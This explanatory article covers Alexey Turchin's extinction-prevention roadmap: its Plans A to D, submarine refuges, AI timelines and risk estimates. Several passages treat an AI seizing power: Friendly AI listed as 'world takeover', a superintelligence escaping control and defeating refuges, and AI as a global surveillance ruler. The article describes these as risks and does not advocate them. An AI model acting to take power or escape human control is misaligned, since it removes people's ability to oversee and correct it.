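# Alexey Turchin's Roadmap for Preventing Human Extinction and the Science for Life Extension Foundation

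## Alexey Turchin, the foundation and the series of maps

The "Plan of Action to Prevent Human Extinction Risks" is a one-page chart of every method Alexey Turchin could find for preventing human extinction. Turchin, a Russian transhumanist writer at the Science for Life Extension Foundation in Moscow, published it in 2015 and kept revising it until at least 2017. Transhumanists believe people should use technology to overcome their biological limits, including ageing and death. The chart, which Turchin calls a roadmap, sorts the methods into Plans A to D, each a fallback for the one before, and lists a group of "bad plans" separately.

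In *Roadmap*, Turchin (2015) presented the chart on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence (AI), and offered small prizes for methods he had missed. The post was up by 5 June 2015, the date of one comment on it. He later posted the roadmap on the EA Forum, the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. That post, *Plan of Action to Prevent Human Extinction Risks*, is dated 14 March 2016 in the forum's archive and links to a companion text of about 50 pages. Turchin's later version of the chart, *All Possible Ways to Prevent Human Extinction Risks*, has a copyright line dated 2014 to 2017, so he presumably began work on the chart in 2014.

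### Terms

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a world scale. Turchin and his frequent co-author David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after a disaster, set the threshold at about one billion deaths. An event of that size would be the worst in recorded history, though most people would survive it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "existential risk" its usual meaning in 2002. He defined it as the risk of an outcome that would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, call this perhaps the most canonical definition. It includes outcomes other than extinction, so a permanent world dictatorship might qualify even if billions of people went on living under it.

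Turchin prefers the narrower term "human extinction risk", which means that every human dies and no later generations follow. He defended the choice when a LessWrong reader suggested that he adopt Bostrom's classification of existential risks. He cited a critique by Emile Torres, who later co-authored that history, and added his own argument that nobody can say what is really good for humanity until someone has worked out how to give an AI good goals, so nobody can yet say what would count as losing humanity's potential. The disasters he feared in this century were much plainer and involved a "visible physical process of destruction". His working test was that at least a few *Homo sapiens* should be alive at any given time.

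The test is easy to apply, but it counts a handful of miserable survivors as a success. Turchin conceded that it was not the best possible definition and that it ought to cover posthumans, beings that descend from people and keep many human properties.

Three more terms recur on the roadmap. Friendly AI is AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any person, whose goals are good for humanity. He hoped that such a system could stop every other existential risk. A singleton, in Bostrom's usage, is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. A world government or a Friendly AI that had taken charge could be one. A refuge is a place where a small group could survive a catastrophe and then rebuild. Turchin has written about using nuclear submarines and remote islands as refuges.

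### A foundation against ageing

Mikhail Batin, who has a background in business and politics, founded the Science for Life Extension Foundation in 2008, according to *Mikhail Batin*, a profile on the longevity site Lifespan.io. The non-profit aimed to support research into longer life. In October 2008 it set up a working group for a programme called "Science Against Aging".

In *Science Against Aging*, the longevity blog Fight Aging! printed extracts from the group's research plan the following year. The planners thought that a project to defeat ageing would cost about 30 billion dollars, and that humankind already had the money and much of the knowledge. But they found that coordination was missing. Researchers worked separately, and neither science nor society had agreed on a goal. The planners proposed joining biophysics, genomics, immunology and several other fields in one framework,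 with an international centre to draw up the programme and promote it.

The foundation had much less than 30 billion dollars. At a charity evening in a Moscow café in April 2009, Batin, then chairman of the board of trustees, told an audience of politicians, businessmen and designers that the first phase of the programme needed ten million rubles. The foundation had three million and wanted investors to supply the rest, according to a translated report in Longevity Science Blog's *News from the 'Science for Life Extension' Foundation*. Batin's campaign also brought the British gerontologist Aubrey de Grey to Moscow that year for public lectures. Fight Aging!'s *25 Scientific Ideas of Life Extension*, named after a booklet the foundation had designed for investors, described the foundation's work as a mix of fundraising, directing research, organising events, advocacy and publishing.

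Human extinction does not come up in these accounts of the foundation's work. One reader of the Longevity Science Blog complained that it was ignoring the disaster of Russian men's very short lives. Another reader replied that "you can't fight for two causes at once". The exchange was not about extinction, and nothing shows that the second reader spoke for the foundation, but the remark fits the foundation's public record well enough.

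### Why longer lives led to extinction

Turchin took up two causes that he saw as closely connected, radical life extension and the prevention of human extinction. He opens *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018), an article in the journal *Human Prospect*, by saying that he writes as a transhumanist. To him, this means believing that a few "super technologies" (nanotechnology, biotechnology and strong AI) will shape the future. He believes they are developing exponentially and will mature this century, making both radical life extension and complete human extinction possible.

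So the hope and the danger come from the same research. Beard and Torres give the example of gene editing, which might one day halt or reverse ageing but might also help someone build an unnaturally dangerous pathogen. The computer scientist Bill Joy proposed in 2000 that humanity give up the most dangerous lines of research altogether. That is hard for a transhumanist to accept, because it could also mean giving up a cure for ageing. Turchin lists the "relinquishment of dangerous science" among his bad plans.

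A second, more personal link appears in a discussion under *Immortality Roadmap*, a companion chart on how an individual might live forever. Turchin wrote there that people need to solve ageing in order to survive until someone creates Friendly AI, which he optimistically expected between 2050 and 2100. Turchin, born in 1973, would be 77 in 2050 and 127 in 2100, so on his own forecast an ordinary lifespan might well be too short. In *A Map of Currently Available Life Extension Methods*, he uses the same reasoning to make a general case for modest health measures, because ten or twenty extra years could keep a person alive until much stronger treatments arrive, and those could allow a life of a thousand years or more.

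Life extension cannot help anyone if humanity dies out in 2045, so people who believe in it have a selfish reason to care about extinction, on top of the usual unselfish ones. But the two concerns can conflict. Someone who hopes technology will rescue them before old age wants it to come quickly, while someone who fears the same technology may want it to slow down. Turchin's roadmap does not settle the matter, and includes boxes for both high-speed development and bans.

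### From a book to thirty maps

Turchin studied physics and art history at Moscow State University and has been active in the Russian transhumanist movement since 2007, according to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Alexei Turchin*. In *avturchin's Shortform*, Turchin dates the movement's organisation to around 2003 and names four founders, not including himself. An early biography on the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* page lists his Russian translations of papers by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, a novel about an attempt to build a world without suffering, and an article arguing that the search for alien radio signals is dangerous because a signal might carry the code of a hostile AI. It also mentions a book in progress, *Structure of the Global Catastrophe*.

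In 2008, Turchin showed the book he was working on to an old family friend, a geologist, for comments. They discussed a hypothetical probe that would melt its way down to the Earth's core. Another scientist had warned that such a probe might release enough gas from the core to kill all life on Earth. The friend remarked that his own institute had designed a simpler and cheaper one. Turchin was surprised at how easily he had come across such an idea. If one acquaintance outside the field knew of a way to destroy humanity, without quite seeing it as such, he thought specialists elsewhere might know of many more. He says he likes exhaustive lists, and he soon had one of around 100 items.

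Turchin has worked at the foundation since 2010, according to Arch Mission Foundation's *Alexey Turchin*. He later decided to break up his Russian books and redo them as charts, which he considered a more contemporary way to present information. He also had a practical reason, telling a reader that the maps attracted more interest than plain text even though the content was mostly the same.

Turchin collected every idea he could find on a subject, chose two variables and arranged the ideas along them. He compared one of the maps to the periodic table, hoping that the arrangement would help predict items nobody had listed yet. He said that he had made around 30 maps and planned more. He also said that each took about a week to draw, at six hours a day, though the ideas had taken him several years.

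Between early June and mid-October 2015, Turchin posted on LessWrong his roadmap for preventing human extinction, a typology of about 100 extinction risks, maps of the ways advanced AI could fail and of proposed AI safety solutions, the immortality roadmap, and maps of digital immortality, currently available life-extension methods and two philosophical puzzles. The series also includes maps of refuges and of the organisations and people working on extinction risks.

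The fallback scheme seems to have first reached the public in writing on life extension. An August 2014 post on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), published ten months before the roadmap appeared on LessWrong, already has a Plan A for personal immortality (defeat ageing) and a Plan B in case the reader dies first (cryonics, the freezing of the body for later revival). By the time of *Multilevel Strategy for Personal Immortality* (Turchin, 2019), that scheme also ran from A to D. In that paper Turchin complains that life extension has plenty of ideas but they are unstructured, nearly the same complaint he had made about extinction risks the year before. The foundation's planners had said something similar about ageing research in 2009, and they too had responded with a comprehensive plan and large diagrams. Turchin may have picked up the habit there, though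 he had been making exhaustive lists since 2008.

### What the affiliation amounted to

There is no evidence that the foundation commissioned or funded the roadmap or the other risk maps, and the available evidence suggests a private project. Turchin gave a personal email address in the LessWrong post and set the terms for reuse himself. He told a commenter that the 500-dollar prize fund came from "personal money earned selling art". The copyright line on the later version names only him, and the Mormon Transhumanist Association calls him an independent researcher.

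Turchin told readers that he worked at the foundation, and if he drew a salary, it may have paid for some of the weeks he spent drawing the maps. On the 2018 article, he listed the foundation as an affiliation alongside Digital Immortality Now, his own start-up, which collects data about people in the hope of one day bringing them back to life. He also worked directly with Batin, though on life extension, the foundation's own subject. Batin is credited with helping on the map of life-extension methods, and Batin, Turchin and three colleagues wrote *Artificial Intelligence in Life Extension* (2017). The safest reading is that the foundation employed Turchin and shared his outlook, but that the risk maps were his own project.

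### Turchin and the first wave

Beard and Torres divide existential risk studies into three waves. They date the first from Bostrom's 2002 paper and trace it to the beliefs that the best future is the one with the most total well-being and that humanity should transcend its biology. The second wave developed alongside effective altruism after 2009 and centred on the ethics of the far future. Researchers in the third wave draw on fields such as disaster studies and environmental science, and are more interested in global systems than in ethics.

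Turchin belongs to the first wave. He translated the 2002 paper into Russian, and he built the roadmap on a forecast of exponential progress, with strong AI around 2050. But he posted the roadmap in 2015 and 2016, on forums where the second wave was well under way. Beard and Torres say that their waves are not cohesive groups, that later waves did not replace earlier ones, and that many scholars have moved between them.

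Turchin's case for the maps also relies little on the first of Bostrom's beliefs, with its sums over trillions of future people. It rests on the fact that extinction is irreversible. He worries more about death than about lost potential, which makes him closer to the atomic scientists who warned of nuclear war after 1945 than to Bostrom. First-wave researchers mostly studied risks one at a time, tracing each from cause to catastrophe and looking for a point at which to stop it. Turchin doubted that this could be enough because, as he wrote in 2018, nobody can know whether a list of specific risks is complete. He wanted measures that would work against many dangers at once, including ones nobody had thought of, so he built the roadmap out of general plans and put the individual risks in a separate map.

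## How the roadmap orders the ways to prevent extinction

The roadmap is a grid, with Plans A to D running from top to bottom and stages running from left to right. The stages go from research through preparation, low-tech measures and high-tech measures to a civilisation that is almost impossible to destroy. An idea's place shows at what point in a disaster it would help and how much preparation or new technology it needs first.

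### Plans and stages

Turchin's 2018 article cites nuclear safety engineering as an earlier example of the fallback scheme, with a Plan B ready in case Plan A fails. He saw two options for Plan A, the most effective plan or the one closest to the cause of the problem. He chose the one closest to the cause, because a plan that acts early leaves a chance to try another afterwards. For nuclear war, Plan A is to prevent the war, Plan B is a missile shield and Plan C is civilian shelters. If prevention fails, people can still go to the shelters, but they can't wait until they need shelters and then try to prevent the war.

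Ordering plans by cause can put a hard plan ahead of an easy one. Turchin's example is global warming, where Plan A is to cut carbon emissions and Plan B is to remove carbon from the atmosphere. He admits that Plan B may be much easier, because Plan A needs so many countries to agree. But a government that goes straight to Plan B discourages everyone else from cutting emissions. Turchin expects no such conflict for extinction risks, because he thinks prevention is generally simpler than survival and more likely to succeed.

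The roadmap's main rule is to prepare all the plans at the same time but use them one at a time. A shelter can take years to build, so work on it has to begin before prevention fails. In 2018 Turchin thought that Elon Musk had the most developed set of such plans. He counted Musk's work on AI safety and electric cars as a Plan A and the proposed Mars colony of a million people as a Plan B. He regarded the disk of data about humanity that Musk had put on the first Falcon Heavy rocket as part of Plan C.

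The rule requires somebody who can see when Plan A has failed and order the move to the next plan. Turchin concedes that his plan "has no agent". It describes what humanity as a whole could do, but humanity is not united.

Every plan has the same five steps. In step 1, researchers work out what the risks are and how to prevent them. Step 2 is promotion, fundraising and building infrastructure, and it cannot succeed without step 1. Step 3 uses existing technology, for example to ban dangerous work or run video surveillance. Step 4 needs future technology, which could end most risks but might also create new ones. In step 5, which Turchin calls "indestructibility", the chance of a global catastrophe is close to zero and civilisation can last indefinitely.

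Turchin's case for step 3 is mostly practical. Simple measures cost less, so people are more likely to carry them out. They can also start sooner and so protect people for longer. Some step 4 projects allow only one attempt. If people built a world-governing superintelligence with the wrong goals, it would prevent them from building a better one.

### What each plan contains

In the 2018 article, Turchin describes the typical man-made catastrophe as a meeting between a dangerous technology and a dangerous actor, such as a terrorist with a virus or an AI programmer who overestimates how well he can control his own system. Plan A is to keep the two apart. Its entries on Turchin's archived map include a "super-UN", prizes for anyone who identifies a new risk, and theoretical work on human values for a Friendly AI.

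Plan B is to survive the catastrophe. It includes stocks of food and seeds, bunkers, and millions of colonies inside asteroids in the Oort cloud, the distant shell of icy bodies around the solar system.

Plan C is for the case where nobody survives. The aim is to leave records for whoever comes next, on very durable disks or in time capsules on the Moon. Turchin also lists preserving mammals, so that intelligent life might evolve again. A later civilisation might use the records to bring humans back. Unless that happens, Plan C doesn't meet Turchin's own test, which requires a few living *Homo sapiens*.

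Plan D is for improbable ideas. One is to ask aliens for help. Another is for people to live interesting lives so that, if the world is a computer simulation, its owners do not switch it off.

The "bad plans" would make a catastrophe more likely. They include depopulation through war or extreme birth control, deliberate small disasters to halt technological progress, and an end to research on extinction risks on the grounds that it only increases them. Turchin listed them for completeness, and in the text that accompanied the early roadmap on the EA Forum, he called them dangerous and not worth implementing. Plan A also includes a totalitarian world government that comes to power after a world war. "I am not advocating for it," Turchin wrote in 2018, adding that it might belong with the bad plans.

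The boundary between Plan A and the bad plans is also unclear. Plan A includes freezing dangerous projects, but relinquishing dangerous science is a bad plan. Plan A also includes worldwide video surveillance, but "computerised totalitarian control" is a bad plan. Both bad plans look like more extreme forms of the Plan A measures, and Turchin gives no rule for telling them apart.

### International control, stage by stage

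The row for international cooperation on Turchin's archived map shows how the stages are supposed to build on each other. The first stage is research, in which scientists draw up a full list of risks, model them, develop a general theory of safety and study the biases that distort people's judgement of danger. The next is social support, in which the researchers form a cooperative and prestigious field, while campaigners lobby politicians, found parties, raise money and educate the public.

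The low-tech stage starts with the super-UN, which would have international laws on extinction risks and separate agencies for particular dangers. Inspectors would work like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Other officials would scan the internet and watch from space. Governments would freeze some projects and confine others to a few controlled research centres. A worldwide risk prevention authority would then have its own police, with a quick-response centre and cameras everywhere.

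In the high-tech stage, much of the protection would come from "active shields." Turchin lists a shield against asteroids, a "bioshield" that would act as a global immune system, a "nanoshield" against self-replicating nanorobots, and a worldwide system for controlling AI. The row ends in a singleton.

The programme begins with a university research project and ends with a world government. No single step looks very large, and Turchin points out that governments already cooperate on some risks, as they did against Ebola. He sees the main difficulties as uniting the planet without a war and restraining the resulting government. He also worries that large institutions are poor at prediction. An institution that notices a danger late has to use more force to stop it.

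### How the versions differ

Turchin kept the letters A to D but moved several of the ideas between them.

| | Early text on the EA Forum | Turchin's archived map, 2014–2017 | Turchin's 2018 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| International and decentralised control | A1, global monitoring | A1, peaceful integration | A1, peaceful integration |
| Friendly AI | A2, a plan of its own | A2, world takeover and strong global control | A2, world takeover |
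| World government by force | Not a named sub-plan | A2, marked "bad plan?" | A2, possibly a bad plan |
| Resilience | A3 | B1 | B1 |
| Space colonisation | A4 | B2 | B2 |
| Bunkers and other refuges | B | B3 | B3 |

The early text had two options under A1, central control and looser, decentralised monitoring based on readers' suggestions, and both stayed in Plan A. By the time of the archived map, Turchin had replaced resilience and space colonisation in A3 with measures that need no global authority, such as quarantines to slow a catastrophe.

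Moving resilience and space colonisation to Plan B makes the scheme more consistent, because Turchin defines Plan B as helping some people live through a catastrophe. Both measures would help some people survive the release of an engineered virus, but neither would prevent it.

Turchin's later heading for Friendly AI, "world takeover", is more explicit about the power it would need. A superintelligence could prevent every other catastrophe only if it had power over everyone able to cause one. The early text made Friendly AI sound like a technical project that a team of researchers could complete and hand over to the world. In 2018 Turchin added that such an AI would have to be a military AI at some stage and would have to work the first time, which he thought very unlikely.

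### Where Plan A leads

According to Turchin, all the variants of Plan A lead to nearly the same outcome, global control through surveillance and some form of AI. He argues that as technology gets cheaper and more powerful, more people can do enormous damage, so surveillance has to cover more people more closely. It has to extend to the whole Earth, because any country without it would become a haven for dangerous work. It also has to include prediction, because reacting after a release or a launch would be too late. He concludes that surveillance on this scale requires AI.

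The variants differ mainly in who or what is at the centre, which could be one superintelligence, a narrow AI with a large array of sensors, or a distributed network of AIs. In the early text, Turchin already expected the two strongest plans to merge as governments became computerised and AI took over the functions of a world government.

The conclusion depends on the premise that very many people will be able to cause a global catastrophe. If the most dangerous technologies stay expensive, and only a few states or companies can use them, inspectors could watch those few and leave everyone else alone. Turchin also mentions measures that need no global control. One is differential technological development, Bostrom's term for introducing protective technologies before dangerous ones. Another is for society to grow wiser about the consequences of new technology faster than the technology advances.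 He expects these measures to supplement monitoring rather than replace it.

Turchin acknowledges that although most of the plans are compatible in their early stages, only one authority can end up in charge of the Earth. It could be a super-UN, an alliance of strong nations, a single country, an AI or even a team of hackers. Several of these might start a world war over the position, and Turchin calls the question of global power a major global risk in its own right. He writes, "There is no simple answer, but I hope that peaceful integration would dominate."

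Turchin counts both world government and powerful AI among the best tools for preventing a catastrophe and among the most likely sources of one. He calls this a circularity and does not resolve it. The circularity weakens the claim that Plan A deals with causes.

### Refuges and Beckstead's objection

Turchin drew a separate map of refuges, which shows one plan in much more detail. One axis runs from existing refuges, to ones people could build with current technology, to ones that need something like advanced nanotechnology. The other axis shows distance from an ordinary city home, which stands in for how hard the refuge is to reach.

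The map's main point is that refuges help in only a narrow range of catastrophes. Turchin thought existing refuges would be enough if an asteroid less than one kilometre across hit the Earth, but that no known shelter would save anybody if the asteroid were more than 20 kilometres across. He thought refuges could be useful against several engineered pandemics at once, a war fought with armies of killer robots, or a cobalt bomb, which is a nuclear weapon designed to spread long-lasting radioactive cobalt. He considered them useless against a hostile superintelligence and unnecessary in an ordinary nuclear war.

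Even within that range, every design has drawbacks. A large refuge can hold enough people to restart civilisation, but enemies will probably know where it is. Small ones are easier to hide, but they hold too few people and run out of supplies sooner. A high-tech shelter may depend on the technologies its occupants are hiding from. Refuges can also add to the danger by giving a blackmailer who threatens to destroy the world a safe place to stay.

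Turchin's preferred solution was to convert old nuclear submarines into refuges, which he called the "Yellow submarine" idea. He worked out the details in 2017 with Brian Patrick Green of Santa Clara University in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, using the US Navy's Ohio class as the example. Each submarine has a crew of 155 and carries 24 missiles weighing 59 tons each. Replacing the missiles would free 1,416 tons for supplies, enough to last the crew five years at five kilograms per person per day. The sea would also cool the reactor, whereas a deep bunker overheats because rock gets about 25°C hotter with every kilometre of depth.

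They estimated that converting one submarine would cost between 100 million and one billion dollars. The longest known stay underwater was three months, and they thought a submarine could last at most five years without an overhaul in port. They guessed that submarine refuges would give humanity a 1 to 10 per cent chance of survival, depending on the catastrophe.

Nick Beckstead, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, had already questioned the value of refuges in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015). He called building a refuge a bet that a catastrophe will happen, that the people in the refuge will survive it, and that they will be able to help civilisation recover in a way that nobody outside could. Most proposed catastrophes fail one of the last two conditions, because they would either kill the people in the refuge too or leave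 plenty of survivors elsewhere.

Beckstead found only two scenarios in which the people in a refuge might plausibly be the sole survivors, an engineered pandemic and a cobalt bomb, and he doubted both. To leave no other survivors, a pandemic would have to reach more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples, and no public record shows that anyone has built a cobalt bomb. Existing bunkers and submarines already partly serve as refuges. He thought a refuge was more likely to help in a famine or social collapse, when it might keep a well-supplied and organised group together, but he suspected that money for biosecurity, nuclear security or emergency food would achieve more.

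Turchin largely accepted this. On the refuges map, he agrees that refuges are of marginal use and should not be the main focus of prevention, though he still thinks humanity should spend part of its budget on them. He and Green disagreed more strongly, arguing that Beckstead had underestimated pandemics and radioactive contamination, which new technology could make much more likely within 20 years. They also added scenarios such as a computer virus that turns robots against people.

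But some of their own figures support Beckstead. In a rough calculation for asteroids, they found that about 97 per cent of impacts would be too small for submarine refuges to matter. Their best reply is that upgrading existing submarines would cost relatively little, by their estimate between $1 million and $100 million. These submarines carry few women and are not equipped for rebuilding, so navies could make them better refuges simply by mixing men and women in the crews and adding seeds, books and tools. Beckstead's objection is strong against building an expensive new bunker, but much weaker against upgrading submarines that navies already run.

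### The dates

The stages also have dates, which now look less plausible than when Turchin set them. Turchin considered his date of around 2050 for strong AI cautious compared with forecasts of a technological singularity around 2030. He warned that the dates could move by decades. His archived map places low-tech defence in 2025–2050 and high-tech defence in 2050–2100.

In 2015, a LessWrong reader warned against the roadmap's dates because AI might come much sooner or much later than they suggested, and either would have large effects on everything else. Turchin replied that the point was "really important" and wondered about using vaguer dates, such as the middle of the century. The reader doubted that wide ranges would solve the problem and proposed labels such as "immediate", "near future" and "distant", based on how many steps remained and how hard they were to forecast. Turchin called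 the suggestion inspiring, but the archived map still has the dates. The table of plans in his 2018 article does not include them.

By then he was already considering that AI might arrive much earlier. *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030* (Turchin, 2021) updated a paper he had written at the end of 2018. He said reviewers of the original had advised him to remove specific predictions about timing, in case they encouraged states to pursue AI. The 2030 in the new title is an early possible date, while 2050 was the date he had expected, so the two are not directly comparable.

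Some current forecasts are earlier still. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

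These dates also change quickly, which suggests the LessWrong reader's advice is sound. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November the group was revising forecasts less than three months old, all of which had given less than a 4 per cent chance to the AI-driven acceleration it now inferred.

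The stages still have to come in the same order if AI arrives earlier, because people must understand a risk before they can raise money to prevent it. But earlier AI removes most of the time that Turchin allowed for step 3. He gave low-tech defence 25 years, and if the November forecast is right, it will have had two or three when the kind of AI he expected around 2050 arrives. No super-UN or worldwide risk prevention authority exists. The Friendly AI row is also at risk, because it requires a solid theory of how to give an AI good goals before anyone builds a superintelligence, and Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align even a superhuman AI researcher.

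Step 3 measures were attractive partly because they would protect people for decades at low cost. With so little time left, their main use is to delay step 4. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which would come under freezing dangerous projects on Turchin's map. Plan B offers little help in the meantime. Turchin and Green say the Ohio submarines only begin to leave service in 2029, and neither thought a submarine could protect anyone from a malicious superintelligence.

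## How Turchin ranked the plans and the risks

Turchin ordered the plans by when they would take effect in a disaster, and he believed this was also roughly the order of their chances of success. His numerical estimates of those chances were low even for the plans he preferred.

### The odds for each plan

In the early text, Turchin gave international control, decentralised monitoring and Friendly AI a 10 per cent chance of success each. He gave resilience, space colonisation and refuges 1 per cent each. Plans C and D got 0.001 per cent, which he called almost symbolic.

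Each figure is the chance that a plan would prevent a global catastrophe if it were the only plan carried out and a catastrophe were otherwise certain. For example, international control alone would save ten out of 100 worlds heading for disaster.

Turchin thought international control was the plan most likely to succeed because it needs no fundamentally new technology or social arrangement. But he thought it would be difficult to unite countries without a war, and that a centralised system might fail. He found decentralised monitoring a little utopian. Friendly AI could do nothing about a nuclear war or an engineered virus that came before it. Space colonies would not stop a hostile AI or a slow-acting biological weapon. Nobody knows which disaster to build refuges for.

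These reasons mix the chance that people will carry out a plan with the chance that it will then work. If countries cannot unite, there will be no super-UN, but even if they create one, it might miss a dangerous laboratory. The difference matters to funders because getting countries to unite takes diplomats and campaigners, while finding dangerous laboratories takes better inspectors.

### Combining the plans

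Turchin cited estimates of a 50 per cent chance of global catastrophe by the end of the century. He hoped that the most effective prevention plan would lower that chance to about 5 per cent, but his own figures fall far short of that.

The following calculation, which is not Turchin's, assumes that people carry out all six main plans and that each succeeds or fails independently of the others. The chance that all six fail is 0.9³ × 0.99³, or about 71 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 29 per cent, and the 50 per cent risk falls to about 35 per cent. Lowering the risk to 5 per cent would require each of the three stronger plans to have a success rate of about 53 per cent instead of 10.

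It is also doubtful that the plans would succeed or fail independently. Countries too divided to set up a super-UN would probably struggle to agree on how to control AI, and a superintelligence that had escaped control could defeat both refuges and space colonies. If the plans tend to fail together, their combined chance of success is lower than 29 per cent. It could be as low as 10 per cent, if the other five plans only worked in cases where international control would have worked anyway. At most it would be 33 per cent, the sum of the six figures, if no two plans ever worked in the same case. The remaining risk would therefore be between 34 and 45 per cent, however much the plans overlap.

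The tenfold cut is possible only if the plans work much better together than separately. Turchin hoped they would, expecting international control to cover the years before strong AI, resilience to support everything else, and shelters and space colonies to draw public attention to the danger. But the plans can also conflict, since only one authority can end up in charge of the Earth. He did not estimate the size of either effect.

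### Costs and side effects

By 2018 Turchin's estimates were coarser. He gave "some version of Plan A" 10 per cent, Plan B 1 per cent and Plan C less than 0.01 per cent, on the same condition as before. If the 10 per cent covers all of Plan A, he had become more pessimistic, because the three stronger plans in the early text total 27 per cent.

Turchin wrote that a proper comparison would measure a plan's value by how much it changes the total probability of catastrophe per dollar spent. That depends in part on the plan's chance of success and its opportunity cost, by which he meant the chance that carrying it out stops other plans from working. Giving up dangerous technologies, for example, would rule out space colonisation. A plan's value also depends on the danger it creates. A shield against nanorobots might malfunction, a world government might turn into a reckless dictatorship, and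 the rise of a Friendly AI might start a war between AIs. He listed other factors that would sway decision-makers, including the loss of life a plan would cause, its price, how long it would take and how strong the evidence for it was.

Turchin's percentages assume that a catastrophe is certain without the plan, so they leave out the danger that the plan itself creates. When a catastrophe is not certain, a plan could cause one. At a 50 per cent risk, a plan that prevents a tenth of catastrophes lowers the risk by five percentage points, so it is worth having only if it would cause a catastrophe in fewer than a tenth of the cases that would otherwise have been safe. If the starting risk is one in six, the limit falls to 2 per cent. That is a demanding standard for a world government or a superintelligence, and Turchin thought it very unlikely that a Friendly AI would work the first time.

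Turchin wrote that Plan B might be better value than Plan A in some situations, and he gave submarine refuges as an example of a measure that adds no new danger. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement in the same article that the order of causes matches the order of expected utility. He never assigned numbers to the criteria, so the article does not settle which claim is right.

Turchin himself preferred to begin by raising awareness, which he hoped would lead to international cooperation alongside decentralised monitoring. A democratic super-UN would follow. It would later get an "AI Nanny", a narrow system for surveillance and prediction that would not be superintelligent or able to improve itself. This path leaves the most dangerous tools until late and avoids superintelligence altogether.

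Turchin thought international control was the best plan for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and for asteroids. He thought a beneficial superintelligence would work best against hostile AI, nanotechnology and advanced biotechnology, which governments are less ready for. The choice between plans therefore depends on which risks are largest.

### A map of a hundred risks

Turchin addressed that question in the typology map. He sorted about 100 risks by their basic mechanism and by the historical period in which they could happen, and graded each as main, possible or hypothetical, though he admitted that not all of them were dangerous. He had paid readers for additions to the roadmap, but he offered no prizes this time, in case prizes made people too creative about new ways to destroy the world. Anyone with an idea too dangerous to publish could send it to him privately.

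One LessWrong reader objected that the map mixed human extinction with the collapse of civilisation. The reader argued that running out of resources could cause a collapse but could not kill everyone. The map also included fascism, which the reader thought merely sounded bad, and left out voluntary extinction. Turchin replied that he meant to show only extinction risks, but that a collapse or a dangerous ideology makes extinction more likely. He promised to move such items to a separate line of "second level risks".

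That is a reasonable fix, but the confusion also affects his main figure. The early text gives 50 per cent as the chance of a global catastrophe this century, while the 2018 article gives it as the astronomer Martin Rees's estimate of the chance of extinction. A catastrophe that kills a billion people must be at least as likely as one that kills everybody, and is probably much more likely, so the same figure is unlikely to be right for both.

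Another reader asked how Turchin had arrived at the probabilities in the columns for 2030 and 2050. He answered that probability means something different for an event that can happen only once and leaves no observers. He said the digits were "more or less arbitrary" and were meant to show that the risks were high and growing, and that they added up to about 50 per cent, in line with other writers. He named Rees and the philosopher John Leslie, whose estimate he gave as 30 per cent over 200 years. At a steady rate, that is only about 16 per cent a century. Turchin had chosen the total first and fitted the individual risks to it, so the map is not evidence for the total.

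He later tried to give the growth in risk a mathematical basis. *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe* (Shovelain and Turchin, 2018) starts with n groups that have access to a dangerous technology, each with a probability p of causing a catastrophe in any year. Over T years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵀ. With 100 groups and a p of 1 in 100,000, it takes about a century to reach 10 per cent. But if the technology gets cheaper and the number of groups grows exponentially, the chance rises from negligible to almost certain in roughly ten years. Shovelain and Turchin thought this "dangerous decade" could begin as early as the 2020s. The paper is a draft that still contains their queries about their own equations, and the result depends on assuming that safeguards do not improve as access spreads.

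### The colour scale

Tonn and Stiefel (2013) complained that no estimate of the risk of human extinction rested on a rigorous and suitable method. Because of this kind of difficulty, Turchin and Denkenberger (2017) proposed a scale of six colours instead of precise numbers in *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*. They modelled it on the Torino scale, which astronomers use to tell the public about dangerous asteroids. They hoped that the public, policymakers and experts from different fields would all use their scale to compare risks. The journal *Futures* published the paper in 2018.

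Each colour stands for a range of probabilities over the next 100 years and for a level of effort. The levels of effort come from later work by the two researchers who made the complaint.

| Colour | Chance of human extinction in 100 years | Level of action | Risks placed there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | Imminent | Extreme war footing | None at present; a larger Cuban missile crisis would qualify |
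| Red | 10–100% | Rationing, population control, strict regulation | Unaligned AI |
| Orange | 0.1–10% | Projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project | Nuclear war, synthetic biology, nanotechnology, a large global food shortfall |
| Yellow | 0.001–0.1% | Major programmes, such as a carbon tax | Natural pandemics, supervolcanoes, global warming |
| Green | 0.00001–0.001% | Minor tax incentives | Asteroids |
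| White | Below 0.00001% | Do nothing | The Sun becoming a red giant |

Turchin and Denkenberger chose wide bands because, they argue, researchers can estimate only the order of magnitude of most risks, and the right response rarely depends on the exact figure. For example, they say an asteroid would call for nearly the same action whether its chance of hitting the Earth was 5 per cent or 25 per cent. This example fits their scale poorly, because 5 per cent is orange and 25 per cent is red.

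The levels of action show how much effort a risk deserves, but they are little help in deciding what to do about it. Population control, for example, would do almost nothing about AI, and Turchin counts extreme birth control among the roadmap's bad plans.

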